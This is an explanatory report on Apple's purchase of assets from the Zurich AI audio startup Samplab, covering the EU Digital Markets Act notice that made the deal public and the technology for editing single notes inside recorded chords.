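# Apple's purchase of assets from the AI audio startup Samplab

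## What the filing disclosed, and who Samplab is

On 19 October 2026 the European Commission added Apple's deal with Samplab GmbH to its online list of acquisitions, which gives short summaries of deals that the largest technology platforms have reported to it. Samplab was a small company in Zurich that made software for editing recorded music. Apple had agreed to buy some of its assets and hire some of its people. Mendes (2026) dates the deal to June in *Apple acquires AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music*. Belfiore (2026) notes in *Apple rachète Samplab, l'app d'édition audio dopée à l'IA* that it became public only through the Commission's list.

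Apple has to report such deals because the European Commission has designated it a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a company whose platform businesses depend on to reach users. The Commission decides this service by service. Its *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023) covered Apple's app store, operating system and web browser. It decided against designating Apple's advertising and maps services in *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026). Music software is not among the designated services either, but the duty to report acquisitions covers digital services generally, as Kolacz (2026) explained in *Apple przejęło Samplab, aplikację do edycji dźwięku z AI*.

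This report uses several terms from music production. A digital audio workstation (DAW) is a program for recording, editing and mixing music. Apple makes two, Logic Pro and the simpler GarageBand. A plugin is a smaller program that runs inside a DAW and adds a function to it. MIDI is a format that stores music as instructions (which note to play, when, and how loud) rather than as sound, so you can change a note by editing a number. Polyphonic audio is a recording in which several notes sound at once, such as a strummed guitar chord. A stem is one part of a mixed recording, such as the vocals or the drums.

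Samplab sold a desktop program and plugins. MacRumors' *Apple Buys AI Audio Editing App Samplab* (2026) lists four functions: converting audio to MIDI, detecting and editing chords, splitting a song into stems, and editing notes in polyphonic audio without changing the original's timbre, or tone colour.

### The wording of the entry

According to the filing text Mendes reproduced, Apple Inc., "through a subsidiary, will acquire certain assets of Samplab GmbH" and will "offer employment to and hire certain Samplab employees". A description of Samplab's business follows. The wording is formulaic, and the easiest way to see which parts are informative is to compare it with other entries about Apple.

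The buyer is a subsidiary that the entry doesn't name. This probably means little, because the same phrase, "through a subsidiary", appears in the Commission's August 2026 entry on PlasmaSolve, a Czech company that makes software for simulating plasma in manufacturing.

The two deals differ in what Apple is buying. The PlasmaSolve deal was for the "entire issued share capital", meaning the whole company, while the Samplab deal is for "certain assets", and the operative sentence contains nothing about shares. On this wording, Samplab GmbH itself is not part of the purchase. Some coverage blurs this distinction. MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring Materials Science Company PlasmaSolve* (2026) opens by describing that deal as one for certain assets and employees, then quotes the notice about the share capital. Errors about Samplab mostly went the other way, with several headlines saying that Apple was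 buying the company or its app outright. Belfiore was more careful and wrote that Apple was buying part of the assets.

The clause about staff covers an offer and then a hiring, so someone could turn Apple down. It refers to "certain" employees without giving a number, which isn't enough to identify them. The entry for Apple's deal with invrs.io, a one-person company working on AI-guided optical design, was more exact. That deal covered certain assets and the firm's "sole employee", according to MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026), and the reporter identified that person from a LinkedIn profile.

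The entry states that Apple "will" acquire assets and hire staff, so it records an agreement and is not evidence that anyone carried it out. Most of the coverage used the past tense. International Business Times UK's *Apple Acquires Samplab's AI Audio App* (2026) reports that Apple has acquired assets and hired staff, and AppleInsider's *AI audio firm Samplab acquired by Apple to boost Logic Pro* (2026) does much the same in its headline. That is the reporters' inference, though they may well be right. Entries reach the public months after Apple sends its information (four months for invrs.io, from October 2025 to February 2026), so a deal described in the future tense can already be complete when the entry appears.

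The June date is also uncertain. Mendes writes that the two companies struck the deal in June, while MacRumors makes the stronger claim that Apple acquired Samplab that month. Neither gives a day. For invrs.io, MacRumors reported the date on which Apple notified the Commission. If June is also a notification date, the two sides could have signed the deal somewhat earlier and transferred the assets at any point afterwards.

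### What is not public

The gaps are large for a deal that news sites covered in at least six languages:

- The price. Kolacz reported that the financial terms were undisclosed, and so did Finance.ua's *Apple купила частину активів швейцарського стартапу Samplab (причини)*.
- Which assets Apple agreed to buy. Source code, trained models, patents, the brand, the web address and the customer list would all fit the phrase "certain assets", and so would any one of them alone.
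- How many employees received an offer, who they were, and whether they accepted.
- Whether the deal has closed, and if so when.
- What Apple wants the technology for. AppleInsider called an extension of Logic Pro likely, and MacRumors wrote that Apple "could" fold the tools into Logic Pro or GarageBand. Finance.ua added that Apple had not confirmed any such plan.

The reports by Kolacz and Finance.ua contain no statement from Apple about the deal, and none from Samplab's founders.

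The number of articles should not add much confidence on any of these points, because they share a few sources. Kolacz relayed MacRumors, and Finance.ua relayed AppleInsider. MacRumors and Mendes both worked from the Commission's entry. The articles agree about "certain assets" and "certain employees" because they all repeat that entry. Facts that do not come from the entry, such as the date Samplab closed, depend on whichever outlet first looked them up.

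### The company

On its website, Samplab said it was founded in Zurich in 2020 to build AI tools that would make working with samples "easier, faster and more creative". A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a musician reuses in a new track. The company expected AI to change the music industry "not by replacing musicians, but rather by giving them super powers". At least as Samplab presented itself, it differed from services that generate finished songs from a text prompt because its users supplied a recording and kept control over what happened to it.

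The same page describes the staff as "a team of friends who love music and engineering" and is signed "Manuel and Gian-Marco". *苹果收购 AI 音频编辑公司 Samplab* (杨, 2026), which relays AppleInsider's reporting for Chinese readers, gives their surnames as Fritsche and Hutter.

杨 estimated that Samplab probably had no more than ten employees and added that, going by LinkedIn, the two founders might be the only people still working there. LinkedIn is weak evidence of headcount because people fill in their own profiles and often forget to update them. If the profiles are accurate, "certain Samplab employees" could mean only Fritsche and Hutter, or even just one of them. The entry's wording would also fit offers to a larger group, such as six of nine employees.

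The founders' page lists no investors, and the articles by Kolacz, 杨 and Finance.ua give no figures for funding, revenue or customers. This makes it hard to estimate the price, or to tell whether Samplab was financially strong or running short of cash when it sold.

The products are better documented than the finances. In February 2023, the music-software site Bedroom Producers Blog ran a sponsored article on Samplab 2, which came as a standalone program and a plugin. The free version accepted samples of up to ten seconds and gave mono output, while the paid version cost $9.99 a month. In June 2025, a year before the deal with Apple, the company added a second plugin, Resynthesizer, which Bedroom Producers Blog covered in *Samplab releases Resynthesizer AI-Powered Sample Rebuilder* (2025).

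A copy of the company's home page from 25 June 2026, Samplab's *The ultimate audio editor for musicians*, shows what it was selling in the month of the deal. There were three plans:

| Plan | Length of audio file | Sound | Resynthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (free) | up to 10 seconds | mono | no |
| Premium | any length, within fair use | stereo | no |
| Complete | any length, within fair use | stereo | yes |

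The free plan had kept its ten-second limit and mono sound since 2023. The page offered monthly and yearly billing and advertised the plugin in two formats, VST3 and AU. AU is Apple's format and the one that its Logic Pro program accepts, so users could run the plugin there before Apple had any stake in Samplab. The page's pictures showed the plugin in two rival DAWs, Ableton Live and FL Studio.

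### The end of the service

Samplab stopped operating on 17 September 2026, Kolacz reported, and its web address now leads to Apple.com. The Commission published the entry about a month after the shutdown, so users lost the service before they could find an explanation in the public record.

iTouch.hu's *Apple új AI technológiával turbózná fel a Logic Pro-t* (2026), a Hungarian article based on The Mac Observer, gives a different sequence, in which Samplab shut its website and social media accounts immediately after the acquisition. This cannot be right if "the acquisition" means the June agreement. The home page was still offering plans on 25 June. An agreement in the last days of June could explain that, but not a closing date in mid-September.

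The two accounts are also consistent if the companies agreed in June, then completed the transfer and closed the service around the middle of September. Buyers and sellers often leave a gap between signing and completion. The redirect to Apple.com lends this reading some support, because whoever controls a web address decides where it leads, and Samplab's owners would have had little reason to send visitors to Apple unless the deal was well advanced. The redirect is the best evidence in the record that the agreement went ahead, but it does not establish a completion date, and Samplab could also have closed early, while the transfer was still pending. Only iTouch.hu reports that the social media accounts were closed, and it gives no separate date for their closure.

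What happened to paying customers is unclear. Neither Kolacz nor iTouch.hu mentions advance notice, refunds, or a final version of the program that would keep working without the company. Anyone who bought a yearly plan on 25 June 2026, when the home page still offered one, had about nine months left on it when Samplab stopped operating.

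## How software changes one note inside a finished recording

Samplab's main feature was note editing: changing the pitch, timing or length of one note in a recording without changing the others. Suppose a songwriter has a recording of a piano playing C, E and G, the chord of C major, and wants A minor at that point in the song. Raising the G to an A is enough, because A minor consists of C, E and A. If the chord is in MIDI, which stores each note separately, the songwriter changes one number. An audio file holds tens of thousands of measurements of the microphone signal per second, and all three notes contributed to each one, so there is no separate entry for the G.

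Samplab's program also did stem separation and audio-to-MIDI transcription, which are different tasks from changing one note. Stem separation can extract the piano from a full song, but the C, E and G are still combined in the piano stem, so the songwriter can't change the G alone. Ramos, who built the stem-separation app Moises, said in Apple's *How Moises splits songs into different parts* that removing the drums from a song was basically impossible before machine learning and became realistic only around 2019.

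Transcription software detects which notes sound and when, and writes them as MIDI. The songwriter can then change the G and play the result through a software piano, but this loses the sound of the original instrument, the room and the player's touch. In *Samplab 2*, Sandzer-Bell (2023) calls this loss the main drawback of Basic Pitch, a free transcription tool from Spotify.

Correcting the pitch of a single voice is easier because a singer produces one note at a time, so the software can move the whole sound at once. Most big studios already did this to vocals by 2008, according to MIT Technology Review's *Digital Sound Separator* (2008). Programs that generate songs from a text prompt avoid the problem because they have no existing performance to preserve.

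### Why the notes are hard to separate

A note on a piano or guitar consists of several simple tones, called partials. The lowest partial, the fundamental, normally sets the pitch we hear. The others, called overtones, have frequencies about two, three, four times that of the fundamental, and so on. The mix of overtones is a large part of why an E on a guitar sounds different from an E on a trumpet.

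In standard tuning, the fundamental of MIDI note number m, in hertz (Hz, vibrations per second), is

f = 440 · 2^((m−69)/12)

The A above middle C (A4) is note 69, so its fundamental is 440 Hz, and each step of one in m is a semitone. G4 is note 67, which gives 392.00 Hz. The first four partials of the notes in the example are:

| Note | 1st partial (Hz) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 261.63 | 523.25 | 784.88 | 1046.50 |
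| E4 | 329.63 | 659.26 | 988.88 | 1318.51 |
| G4 (before the edit) | 392.00 | 783.99 | 1175.99 | 1567.98 |
| A4 (after the edit) | 440.00 | 880.00 | 1320.00 | 1760.00 |

G4's second partial is only 0.89 Hz below C4's third. To raise the G, the software has to move the tone at 783.99 Hz up to 880 Hz and leave the one at 784.88 Hz where it is. Similarly, G4's fourth partial is 1.77 Hz from C4's sixth. Partials this close are common in music because most chords contain a fifth, the interval between C and G, whose two notes have frequencies in a ratio of almost exactly 3 to 2.

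Software usually measures frequencies with the Fourier transform. To tell two steady tones apart, the transform needs a stretch of sound whose length in seconds is about one divided by the difference between their frequencies in hertz, which here is a little over 1.1 seconds. At 120 beats per minute a beat lasts half a second, and a piano note is fading the whole time. Software normally works with much shorter stretches, called windows. *Harmonica* (Ou, Martel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a window of 2,048 samples at 16,000 samples per second, which lasts 0.128 seconds. Its frequency bands are 7.8 Hz apart, about the distance between the C below middle C and the C sharp next to it. A longer window would give finer frequencies but would blur the moment when each note starts.

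So the software finds one bump near 784 Hz and has to estimate how much of it comes from each note. The bump's height alone isn't enough, because two tones that close together alternately reinforce and partly cancel each other. If the G contributes a strength of 3 and the C a strength of 2, the total varies between 1 and 5 from moment to moment.

A wrong estimate is inaudible while the notes stay in place, since the shares still add up to the original sound, but it can be heard after the edit. If the software assigns everything near 784 Hz to the G, the C's third partial moves up with it to about 881 Hz, and the C sounds hollow and the new A too bright. If the software assigns everything to the C, part of the old G stays behind, and a listener may hear a faint high G over the A minor chord.

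Octaves are harder to separate than fifths, because every partial of the upper note coincides with a partial of the lower one. A writer for ProSoundWeb turned an A minor guitar chord into A major by dragging the C up to C sharp in Melodyne, an editing program from the German company Celemony. The edit worked, but Melodyne detected only four of the chord's five notes because it had merged the low A and the high A into one.

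Real instruments add further difficulties. *On a Separate Note* (Chou, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2026) lists overtones that stray from whole-number multiples of the fundamental frequency, vibrato, room acoustics, and the percussive attack at the start of a note, which spreads over many frequencies.

### Melodyne and the usual steps

Melodyne was the first commercial product that could change one note inside a recorded chord. Its inventor, Peter Neubäcker, demonstrated the feature, called Direct Note Access, in March 2008, and it reached customers in late 2009 (Senior, 2010, *Peter Neubäcker*). Earlier versions looked for the repeating pattern in the sound wave of a single voice. Neubäcker told Senior that he had to start from scratch because chords have no such simple pattern.

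Neubäcker (2009) publicly described the new procedure in a European patent application, *Verfahren zur klangobjektorientierten Analyse und zur notenobjektorientierten Bearbeitung polyphoner Klangaufnahmen*. Other systems use broadly similar steps.

1. **Time-frequency analysis.** The program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and applies the Fourier transform to each. This gives the energy at every time and frequency, which Neubäcker compares to a landscape with energy as the height. His example uses points about 0.01 seconds and 5 cents apart, a cent being a hundredth of a semitone.
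2. **Note detection.** The program searches this landscape for notes. It expects a note to have a continuous pitch curve and overtones near whole-number multiples of the fundamental. It also looks for sudden bursts without a pitch, such as a pluck. If a pitched sound follows a burst immediately, the program can attach the burst to that note.
3. **Assigning energy.** For each note the program calculates what proportion of the energy at each time and frequency belongs to it. This is the step that has to divide the bump at 784 Hz.
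4. **Shifting.** The program turns the G's share back into sound, and the user drags it up two semitones. Every frequency in it rises by a factor of 2^(2/12), or about 1.122.
5. **Resynthesis.** The program plays the shifted note together with the original recording minus the old note's share.

Neubäcker considered the third step the new part of the invention, since other programs could already detect notes. He also told Senior that the greatest difficulty was dividing an overtone between notes. If the user changes nothing, the subtraction and addition in the final step cancel out and the original recording comes back intact.

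Shifting a note can sound wrong even when the separation is perfect. The body of a guitar, or a singer's throat, strengthens certain fixed ranges of frequency, known as formants. Playing a higher note on the same guitar doesn't move those ranges. Software that multiplies every frequency by 1.122 moves a resonance at 1,000 Hz to 1,122 Hz, as if the guitar had shrunk. The error grows with the size of the shift, so some programs estimate the formants and move them back to their original frequencies.

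Neubäcker's application acknowledges several limits. The method usually treats two instruments playing the same pitch together as one object. Synthetic sounds may not follow the overtone pattern it assumes. The analysis also needs some seconds of recorded context, which rules out live use. In 2010 Neubäcker told Senior that wide vibrato inside a chord still came out as many separate notes.

Detection errors affect every later step, so Melodyne lets users correct the detected notes by hand before editing. Celemony's *Note Assignment Mode* warns that a note detected in the wrong octave will sound unnatural when the user transposes it. The same guide says a xylophone is much easier to analyse than a distorted guitar, whose overtones are more complex.

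Academic researchers often used a different method for dividing the energy, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It treats the energy landscape as a table V, with a row for each frequency and a column for each moment, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

V ≈ W · H

W holds a template for each note, which records how strong its partials are relative to one another. H records how strongly each note sounds at each moment. No entry can be negative, because a note can't contain less than zero energy. The computer adjusts W and H until their product is close to V. Note k's share at frequency f and time t is then

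W(f,k)·H(k,t) / Σⱼ W(f,j)·H(j,t)

where the sum runs over all the notes. If the templates predict a strength of 3 from the G near 784 Hz and 1 from the C, the G gets three quarters of the energy there. The method can learn those templates from the partials that stand clear and from moments when fewer notes are sounding. Its weakness is that a real note changes as it fades, and a fixed template can't follow it. Chou and colleagues add that such methods have trouble with octaves, with overtones off their expected places, and with attacks.

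### Neural networks for finding notes

A neural network learns from recordings whose correct answers are known, so nobody has to define in advance what a note looks like. Most published work uses networks for detection, the second step above.

Harmonica, a transcription system built by Ou and colleagues at the music company BandLab, combines learning with a built-in rule about overtones. To judge whether energy at some frequency is the fundamental of a note, the network compares it with energy at related frequencies. In the example chord, the bump at 784 Hz could be a high G. Energy at 1,568 Hz supports that reading, but energy at 392 Hz and 262 Hz suggests that the bump is an overtone of lower notes. When Ou and colleagues removed this comparison from one version of the network, its score for finding notes fell from 0.889 to 0.822.

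That score is the note F1, the standard measure of transcription. A detected note counts as correct if it has the right pitch and starts within 50 milliseconds of the true note. Precision (P) is the fraction of detected notes that are correct, and recall (R) is the fraction of true notes that the program found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the chord is C–E–G, a program that reports C, E and A has a precision and recall of two thirds each, so its F1 is 0.667. A program that reports only C and E has an F1 of 0.8 because it reports no wrong notes. *Advancing Multi-Instrument Music Transcription* (Chaturvedi, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) works through equivalent cases to explain the scoring of a 2025 competition.

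On MAESTRO, a large collection of classical piano recordings, the biggest version of Harmonica reached an F1 of 0.968. The score fell to 0.878 when a note also had to end at the right time. This matters for editing because if the software ends a note too early, its tail stays at the old pitch. On a collection made up mostly of distorted electric guitar, the F1 was 0.750 when end times were ignored.

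High scores on MAESTRO don't carry over well to other material, even other piano music. In *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models*, Marták, Hu and Widmer (2025) tested five transcription systems trained mainly on that collection. They re-recorded 20 of its test pieces on their own computer-controlled piano, keeping the notes the same and changing only the sound. They also recorded 100 pieces from ten genres. F1 fell by 20 percentage points from the change of sound and 14 from the change of genre. This matters for a product like Samplab, whose customers could load any sample they liked.

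Complete songs are harder still. In *MuScriptor*, Rouard, Krause and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 170,000 real recordings and tested it on 372 tracks, most of them with several instruments. It reached a note F1 of 60.4 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for YourMT3+, an earlier leading system. That's a large improvement, but someone using its output to edit notes would still have to deal with many wrong or missing notes.

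In the 2025 competition, the best system scored 0.60. Its precision was 0.91 on pieces for one instrument and 0.46 on pieces for three, though only six of the 76 test pieces were for one instrument. The competition also required systems to identify the instrument playing each note, which a note editor doesn't need to do.

### Neural networks for separating notes

There is much less research on the third step, dividing the energy between single notes. The closest published match to what Samplab did is NoteSep, which Chou and colleagues released in September 2026. It starts from a recording and a score that gives the pitch, start and end of every note. One network, NoteGrab, extracts the notes one at a time. A second network then compares the results and divides the energy between notes that sound together. As in NMF, each note's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, but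 the second network computes the weights from the context.

Chou and colleagues demonstrate this second stage on a piano chord containing two A flats an octave apart. The second partial of the lower note overlaps the fundamental of the upper one near 831 Hz. When the two notes were extracted separately, together they had more energy than the recording contained, and the second stage reduced both.

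They measured quality with a form of signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares an extracted note with a clean recording of the same note:

SDR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the true note / energy of the error)

The score is in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the error has as much energy as the note, and at 10 dB it has a tenth as much. The version used here, SI-SDR, first rescales the true note to fit the output, so a wrong volume alone doesn't count as an error. The test set had 3,473 notes from 16 instruments, none of which were in the network's training data. The researchers also made 13,892 edits to pitch, timing and loudness, and scored the finished mix with a model of human hearing, where a higher score is better.

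| Method | Median SI-SDR per note (dB) | Score of the mix after editing |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 2.49 | 43.40 |
| NoteGrab alone | 5.09 | 32.38 |
| NoteSep (both stages) | 7.39 | 71.08 |

At 7.39 dB the error has about 18 percent of the note's energy, and at 2.49 dB about 56 percent. NoteGrab, in the middle row, extracted cleaner single notes than NMF but produced a worse edited mix, because nothing forced its notes to add up to the original recording.

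Chou and colleagues also ran Melodyne 5.4.2 on the test set. It found 54 percent of the notes at the right pitch and time, and the median SI-SDR for those was −3.88 dB, against 9.24 dB for NoteSep. They caution that the two results aren't directly comparable, since Melodyne had to find the notes itself while NoteSep had the musical score. SI-SDR also compares sound waves point by point, so it can penalise differences a listener wouldn't notice.

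NoteSep isn't ready for studio use either. It works on audio at 16,000 samples per second, which can't contain frequencies above 8,000 Hz. It also needs a score, which most producers don't have for the samples they download. Samplab didn't require its customers to supply one, so its software had to detect the notes as well as separate them.

### Samplab's products

Samplab's first product was a free plugin. According to the company's description, which Synthtopia reproduced, the user dragged an audio file into the plugin, which sent it to Samplab's server. The server separated the notes and returned them with a MIDI file. The plugin then behaved like an instrument, playing the separated notes as the user edited the MIDI in the DAW. The company said the result should sound the same as the original if the MIDI was unchanged. Rintoul (2021) quoted the same description on a music-software forum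 on 27 August 2021, so the plugin was available by then.

The first plugin could handle at most 127 notes per sample, a limit that probably comes from MIDI. MIDI velocity measures how hard someone strikes a key, and it runs from 1 to 127 for a sounding note. According to Samplab, a later version of the function spread the notes of a sample "across the velocity range". If the first plugin used velocity to label which piece of audio to play, it would have had only 127 labels.

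Samplab then released a desktop program. According to Dobrev's *Samplab First look and Review*, the founders thought the common plugin standards were too restrictive for what they wanted to do. The program had its own editor, which showed notes as bars on a grid, and it could match the key and tempo of several tracks. Paying customers could edit up to 100 seconds per file for €7 a month. The free version already had a ten-second limit. At 120 beats per minute, ten seconds is five four-beat bars, which is enough for many loops but too short for a verse.

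Samplab 2 was out by January 2023 and put the editor inside the plugin, so users no longer had to go through the DAW's MIDI track to move a note. The premium plan dropped the 100-second cap and, as Rekkerd reported, gave users extra controls for each note, such as its position between the left and right speakers. The program could split a recording into four stems (vocals, drums, bass and everything else) and edit the notes in each.

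Samplab had two functions that built on note editing and were meant to save the user from working note by note. The first detected the chords in a recording and, when the user picked a replacement chord, moved the notes to fit. In the earlier example, the songwriter would choose A minor without having to know that the G must become an A. The second changed the key and tempo of several samples to make them match. Software can shift a whole sample to another key without separating its notes, but it has to separate them to change the sample from major to minor, because only some of the notes move.

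The Resynthesizer of 2025 instead turned a "one-shot", a short sample of a single sound, into an instrument that the user could play across the keyboard. Rekkerd's *Samplab releases Resynthesizer plugin at intro offer* describes an AI engine that rebuilt the harmonic and percussive parts of the sound separately, each with its own controls. Users could also blend two samples into a new sound. A permanent licence had an introductory price of €77.99 and, according to Schmahl's *Samplab Resynthesizer Combines Samples and Synthesis With AI*, a regular price of €129.99.

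### What reviewers found

Three outlets tried the note editor and published informal reviews of some length. None of them measured the results or compared Samplab and Melodyne on the same recordings.

The reviewers agreed that Samplab was easy to use. Dobrev rated the desktop program four out of five and called it a kind of light Melodyne. Magnetic Magazine's *Samplab 2 review* (2023) praised how quickly a user could drag in a file and start editing, and reported good results with vocals, many lead sounds and synthesizers playing one note at a time.

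The same reviewer had trouble with acoustic guitars and other dense sounds, where the notes he moved "suffered from severe formant-like artifacts that made them almost unusable". Dense sounds have many strong partials, which collide more often, so poor separation may be part of the cause. The formant-like quality suggests that the shifting step may also have contributed. This was a serious weakness for a product whose selling point was polyphonic audio, since older pitch-correction tools could already handle single voices and single-note synthesizers.

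Sandzer-Bell, who wrote for the plugin maker AudioCipher, found the pitch detection good overall, but less reliable on samples with heavy effects. Sometimes Samplab treated several notes as one long note, so dragging it moved all of them and put some out of key. The user could slice the long note and move only one piece, which helped with consecutive notes but wouldn't separate simultaneous ones. He also advised keeping pitch changes small to avoid artifacts, which one would expect if the formants moved with the notes.

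Dobrev complained about the automatic matching because its analysis could be off by a beat, a semitone or a bar, and the user had to correct it.

Opinions of the first plugin were more mixed. MusicRadar judged it less sophisticated than Melodyne but still impressive for a free tool. One Synthtopia reader complained of audible artifacts. Another heard artifacts in the individual separated notes but found them less noticeable when the notes were played together. This fits the chord example, in which errors partly cancel as long as the notes stay in place. The same reader couldn't drag samples into the plugin in Logic Pro and had to load them another way.

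Several Synthtopia readers objected to sending their samples to a company's server. Reports differ on whether the uploads continued. Dobrev wrote that the desktop program did everything on the user's computer, but Sandzer-Bell and Magnetic Magazine both reported that Samplab 2 uploaded samples for analysis. Magnetic Magazine added that users could keep editing offline after the analysis, which may explain Dobrev's impression. On MuseHub, a download service, Samplab credited "powerful AI processors in the cloud" for the program's speed.

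### What Samplab disclosed about its method

Samplab published much less about its method than Celemony's founder did about his. In an interview for venture.ch's *Effortless music creation*, Samplab's founders said the product's core was an "audio editing algorithm based on Machine Learning" that could edit each note in any audio file. The interview and the product descriptions show that the early plugin separated notes on a server and that stem separation ran in the cloud. The Resynthesizer used an AI engine on the user's own computer.

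The founders' interview and product pages don't describe the design of the networks, the recordings they learned from, or any test results. They also don't specify whether the note editor divided up the energy of the original recording, as Melodyne and NoteSep do, or used a network to generate each note from scratch. The Resynthesizer shows that the company could rebuild single sounds by 2025, but the note editor may have worked differently.

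Chou and colleagues describe NoteSep as, to their knowledge, the first deep-learning method for separating notes with the help of a score. Samplab had by then offered note editing for five years, but it didn't ask users for a score or publish its method, and a company's unpublished software doesn't normally count as prior research. Other developers working on the same problem therefore seem to have had few published neural methods to copy.

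It is unclear whether the server was still necessary by 2026. Ou and colleagues ran a medium-sized version of Harmonica on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, which transcribed a 156-second guitar recording in under five seconds. Separation needs more computing power. NoteSep ran on an Nvidia A10, a graphics processor made for data centres, and took about half a second to process two seconds of music with 16 notes.

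## Why EU law made the deal public

Apple's purchase of assets from Samplab became public because Article 14 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires gatekeepers such as Apple to tell the European Commission about companies they intend to buy. The deal would normally have stayed private, since competition authorities usually review a takeover only when the companies' sales pass certain thresholds, and Samplab probably had no more than ten employees.

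### Who has to report, and which deals

The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain size thresholds. It must have had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same platform service in at least three member states, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running.

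Apple contested parts of its designation in court, including the European Commission's treatment of the App Store as a single service. In July 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed Apple's actions over the App Store and the iPhone operating system, according to the Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026) reports that the court also dismissed separate claims about iMessage.

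Apple had to report the Samplab deal even though the judgment had not yet come, because a court challenge doesn't suspend a designation. Apple's court cases also did not concern its Safari browser, and one designated service is enough to make the whole company a gatekeeper. Apple is buying through a subsidiary, but the duty still applies because the DMA treats a company and the businesses it controls as one undertaking.

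A gatekeeper has to report a deal if it meets two conditions:

- The deal is a concentration, the EU merger-law term for a lasting change of control over a company or part of one. Whether hiring staff and buying some assets amounts to that depends on the case, but Apple reported this deal anyway.
- The target provides a platform service or any other service in the digital sector, or enables the collection of data. The digital sector covers anything provided by means of online services. Samplab sold subscriptions on its website and analysed customers' samples on its servers, so it fits easily.

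Neither condition depends on the target's size, because all the thresholds above concern the gatekeeper. Article 14 also applies whether or not EU or national merger rules would require a filing. This is why the Commission's list includes invrs.io, a company with one employee. The target's location doesn't matter either. Samplab was in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition* page describes a filing about Animato, a small Californian maker of video-chat avatars.

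Article 14 requires the gatekeeper to report after it concludes the agreement and before it carries out the deal. The article sets no deadline in days, so a gatekeeper could report on the day it signs or months later if the deal is still pending.

A gatekeeper that deliberately or negligently fails to report a deal, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Apple's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $416 billion, so the maximum would be around $4.2 billion. Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under a different article of the DMA, for restricting how app developers told users about offers outside the App Store. Even so, the possible fine far outweighs the effort of filling in a form, so a gatekeeper has good reason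 to report a deal when it isn't sure that the duty applies.

### What the Commission receives and what it publishes

Article 14 lists the minimum contents of a notice. The gatekeeper must describe the companies involved, their turnover in the EU and worldwide, and their fields of activity. It must also give the deal's value or an estimate, summarise its nature and rationale, and list the member states concerned. If the deal relates to one of its platform services, the gatekeeper must also report that service's EU turnover and numbers of users.

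In its template for these notices, the European Commission asks for more detail. It issued the template on 14 July 2023, and its *Digital Markets Act (DMA) Legislation* page lists an update on 27 October of that year. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission’s Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform*, a legal blog post about the July version, describes the additions. The gatekeeper must explain how the target's digital products overlap with its own, what data the deal would let it collect, and what other commercially relevant assets the target has, such as intellectual property. It must also list every jurisdiction, inside or outside Europe, where merger authorities have received or should receive a filing.

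The European Commission publishes only a non-confidential summary of each deal, which the template limits to 500 words. Under the Commission's guidance for gatekeepers, the summary should name the companies and describe their fields of activity and the nature of and reasons for the transaction.

| Information | Sent to the Commission | Expected in the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the companies | yes | yes |
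| Fields of activity | yes | yes |
| Nature of the deal and reason for it | yes | yes |
| Value of the deal, or an estimate | yes | no |
| Turnover in the EU and worldwide | yes | no |
| Overlap with the gatekeeper's products | yes | no |
| Target's intellectual property and other key assets | yes | no |
| Data the deal would let the gatekeeper collect | yes | no |
| Merger filings in other jurisdictions | yes | no |

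This is why no price appeared for Samplab. If Apple filled in the template properly, the Commission has had the price, or at least an estimate, since June. The template also asks about intellectual property, so the Commission should know more than the public about what "certain assets" means. Article 14 obliges the Commission to take account of companies' legitimate interest in protecting business secrets, and the price of a private deal could easily qualify as one. Apple could have included the price in the summary, but it had little reason to.

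The gatekeeper supplies both the confidential and non-confidential summaries, so Apple probably wrote the phrases that recur in the entries on Samplab and PlasmaSolve.

The public summary is supposed to include the rationale for the deal. A gatekeeper can satisfy this requirement with a very general sentence, and the summary can be shorter than the 500-word maximum. If the Samplab entry had given a clear reason for the purchase, reporters would have had less need to guess about Logic Pro.

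### The four-month delay

The DMA requires the Commission to publish a list of acquisitions only once a year, but the Commission adds summaries throughout the year and aims to publish each one "not earlier than four months after receipt of the information". The four-month minimum comes from the Commission's own guidance, not the DMA, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

The Commission published its summary of the Samplab deal on 19 October 2026, so if it kept to its rule, it had received Apple's notice by 19 June. It also publishes the notification date alongside each summary, so the June date in the reports by Mendes and MacRumors may well be when Apple sent the notice. If so, Apple sent it between 1 and 19 June.

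Apple could only report the deal once there was an agreement, so the two companies must have reached one by 19 June at the latest, possibly in May or earlier. Samplab's home page was still offering subscriptions on 25 June, so it seems that the company went on advertising yearly plans for at least six days after it had agreed to sell.

Apple had to notify the Commission before carrying out the deal, so it did not take over the assets before June unless it broke the rule. Article 14 sets no deadline for completing a deal, and a gatekeeper doesn't have to report that one has closed, except in the rare case where the purchase brings it another platform service large enough for designation. The Commission's list will therefore probably never show when, or whether, Apple completed the Samplab deal.

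The delay from June to October is normal, as the invrs.io entry showed, and is no sign that the Commission gave Samplab special scrutiny. Apple reported its Animato deal in January 2026, and MacRumors found the entry in May. The filing on Play, an app design tool, also appeared after four months.

### How the duty differs from merger control

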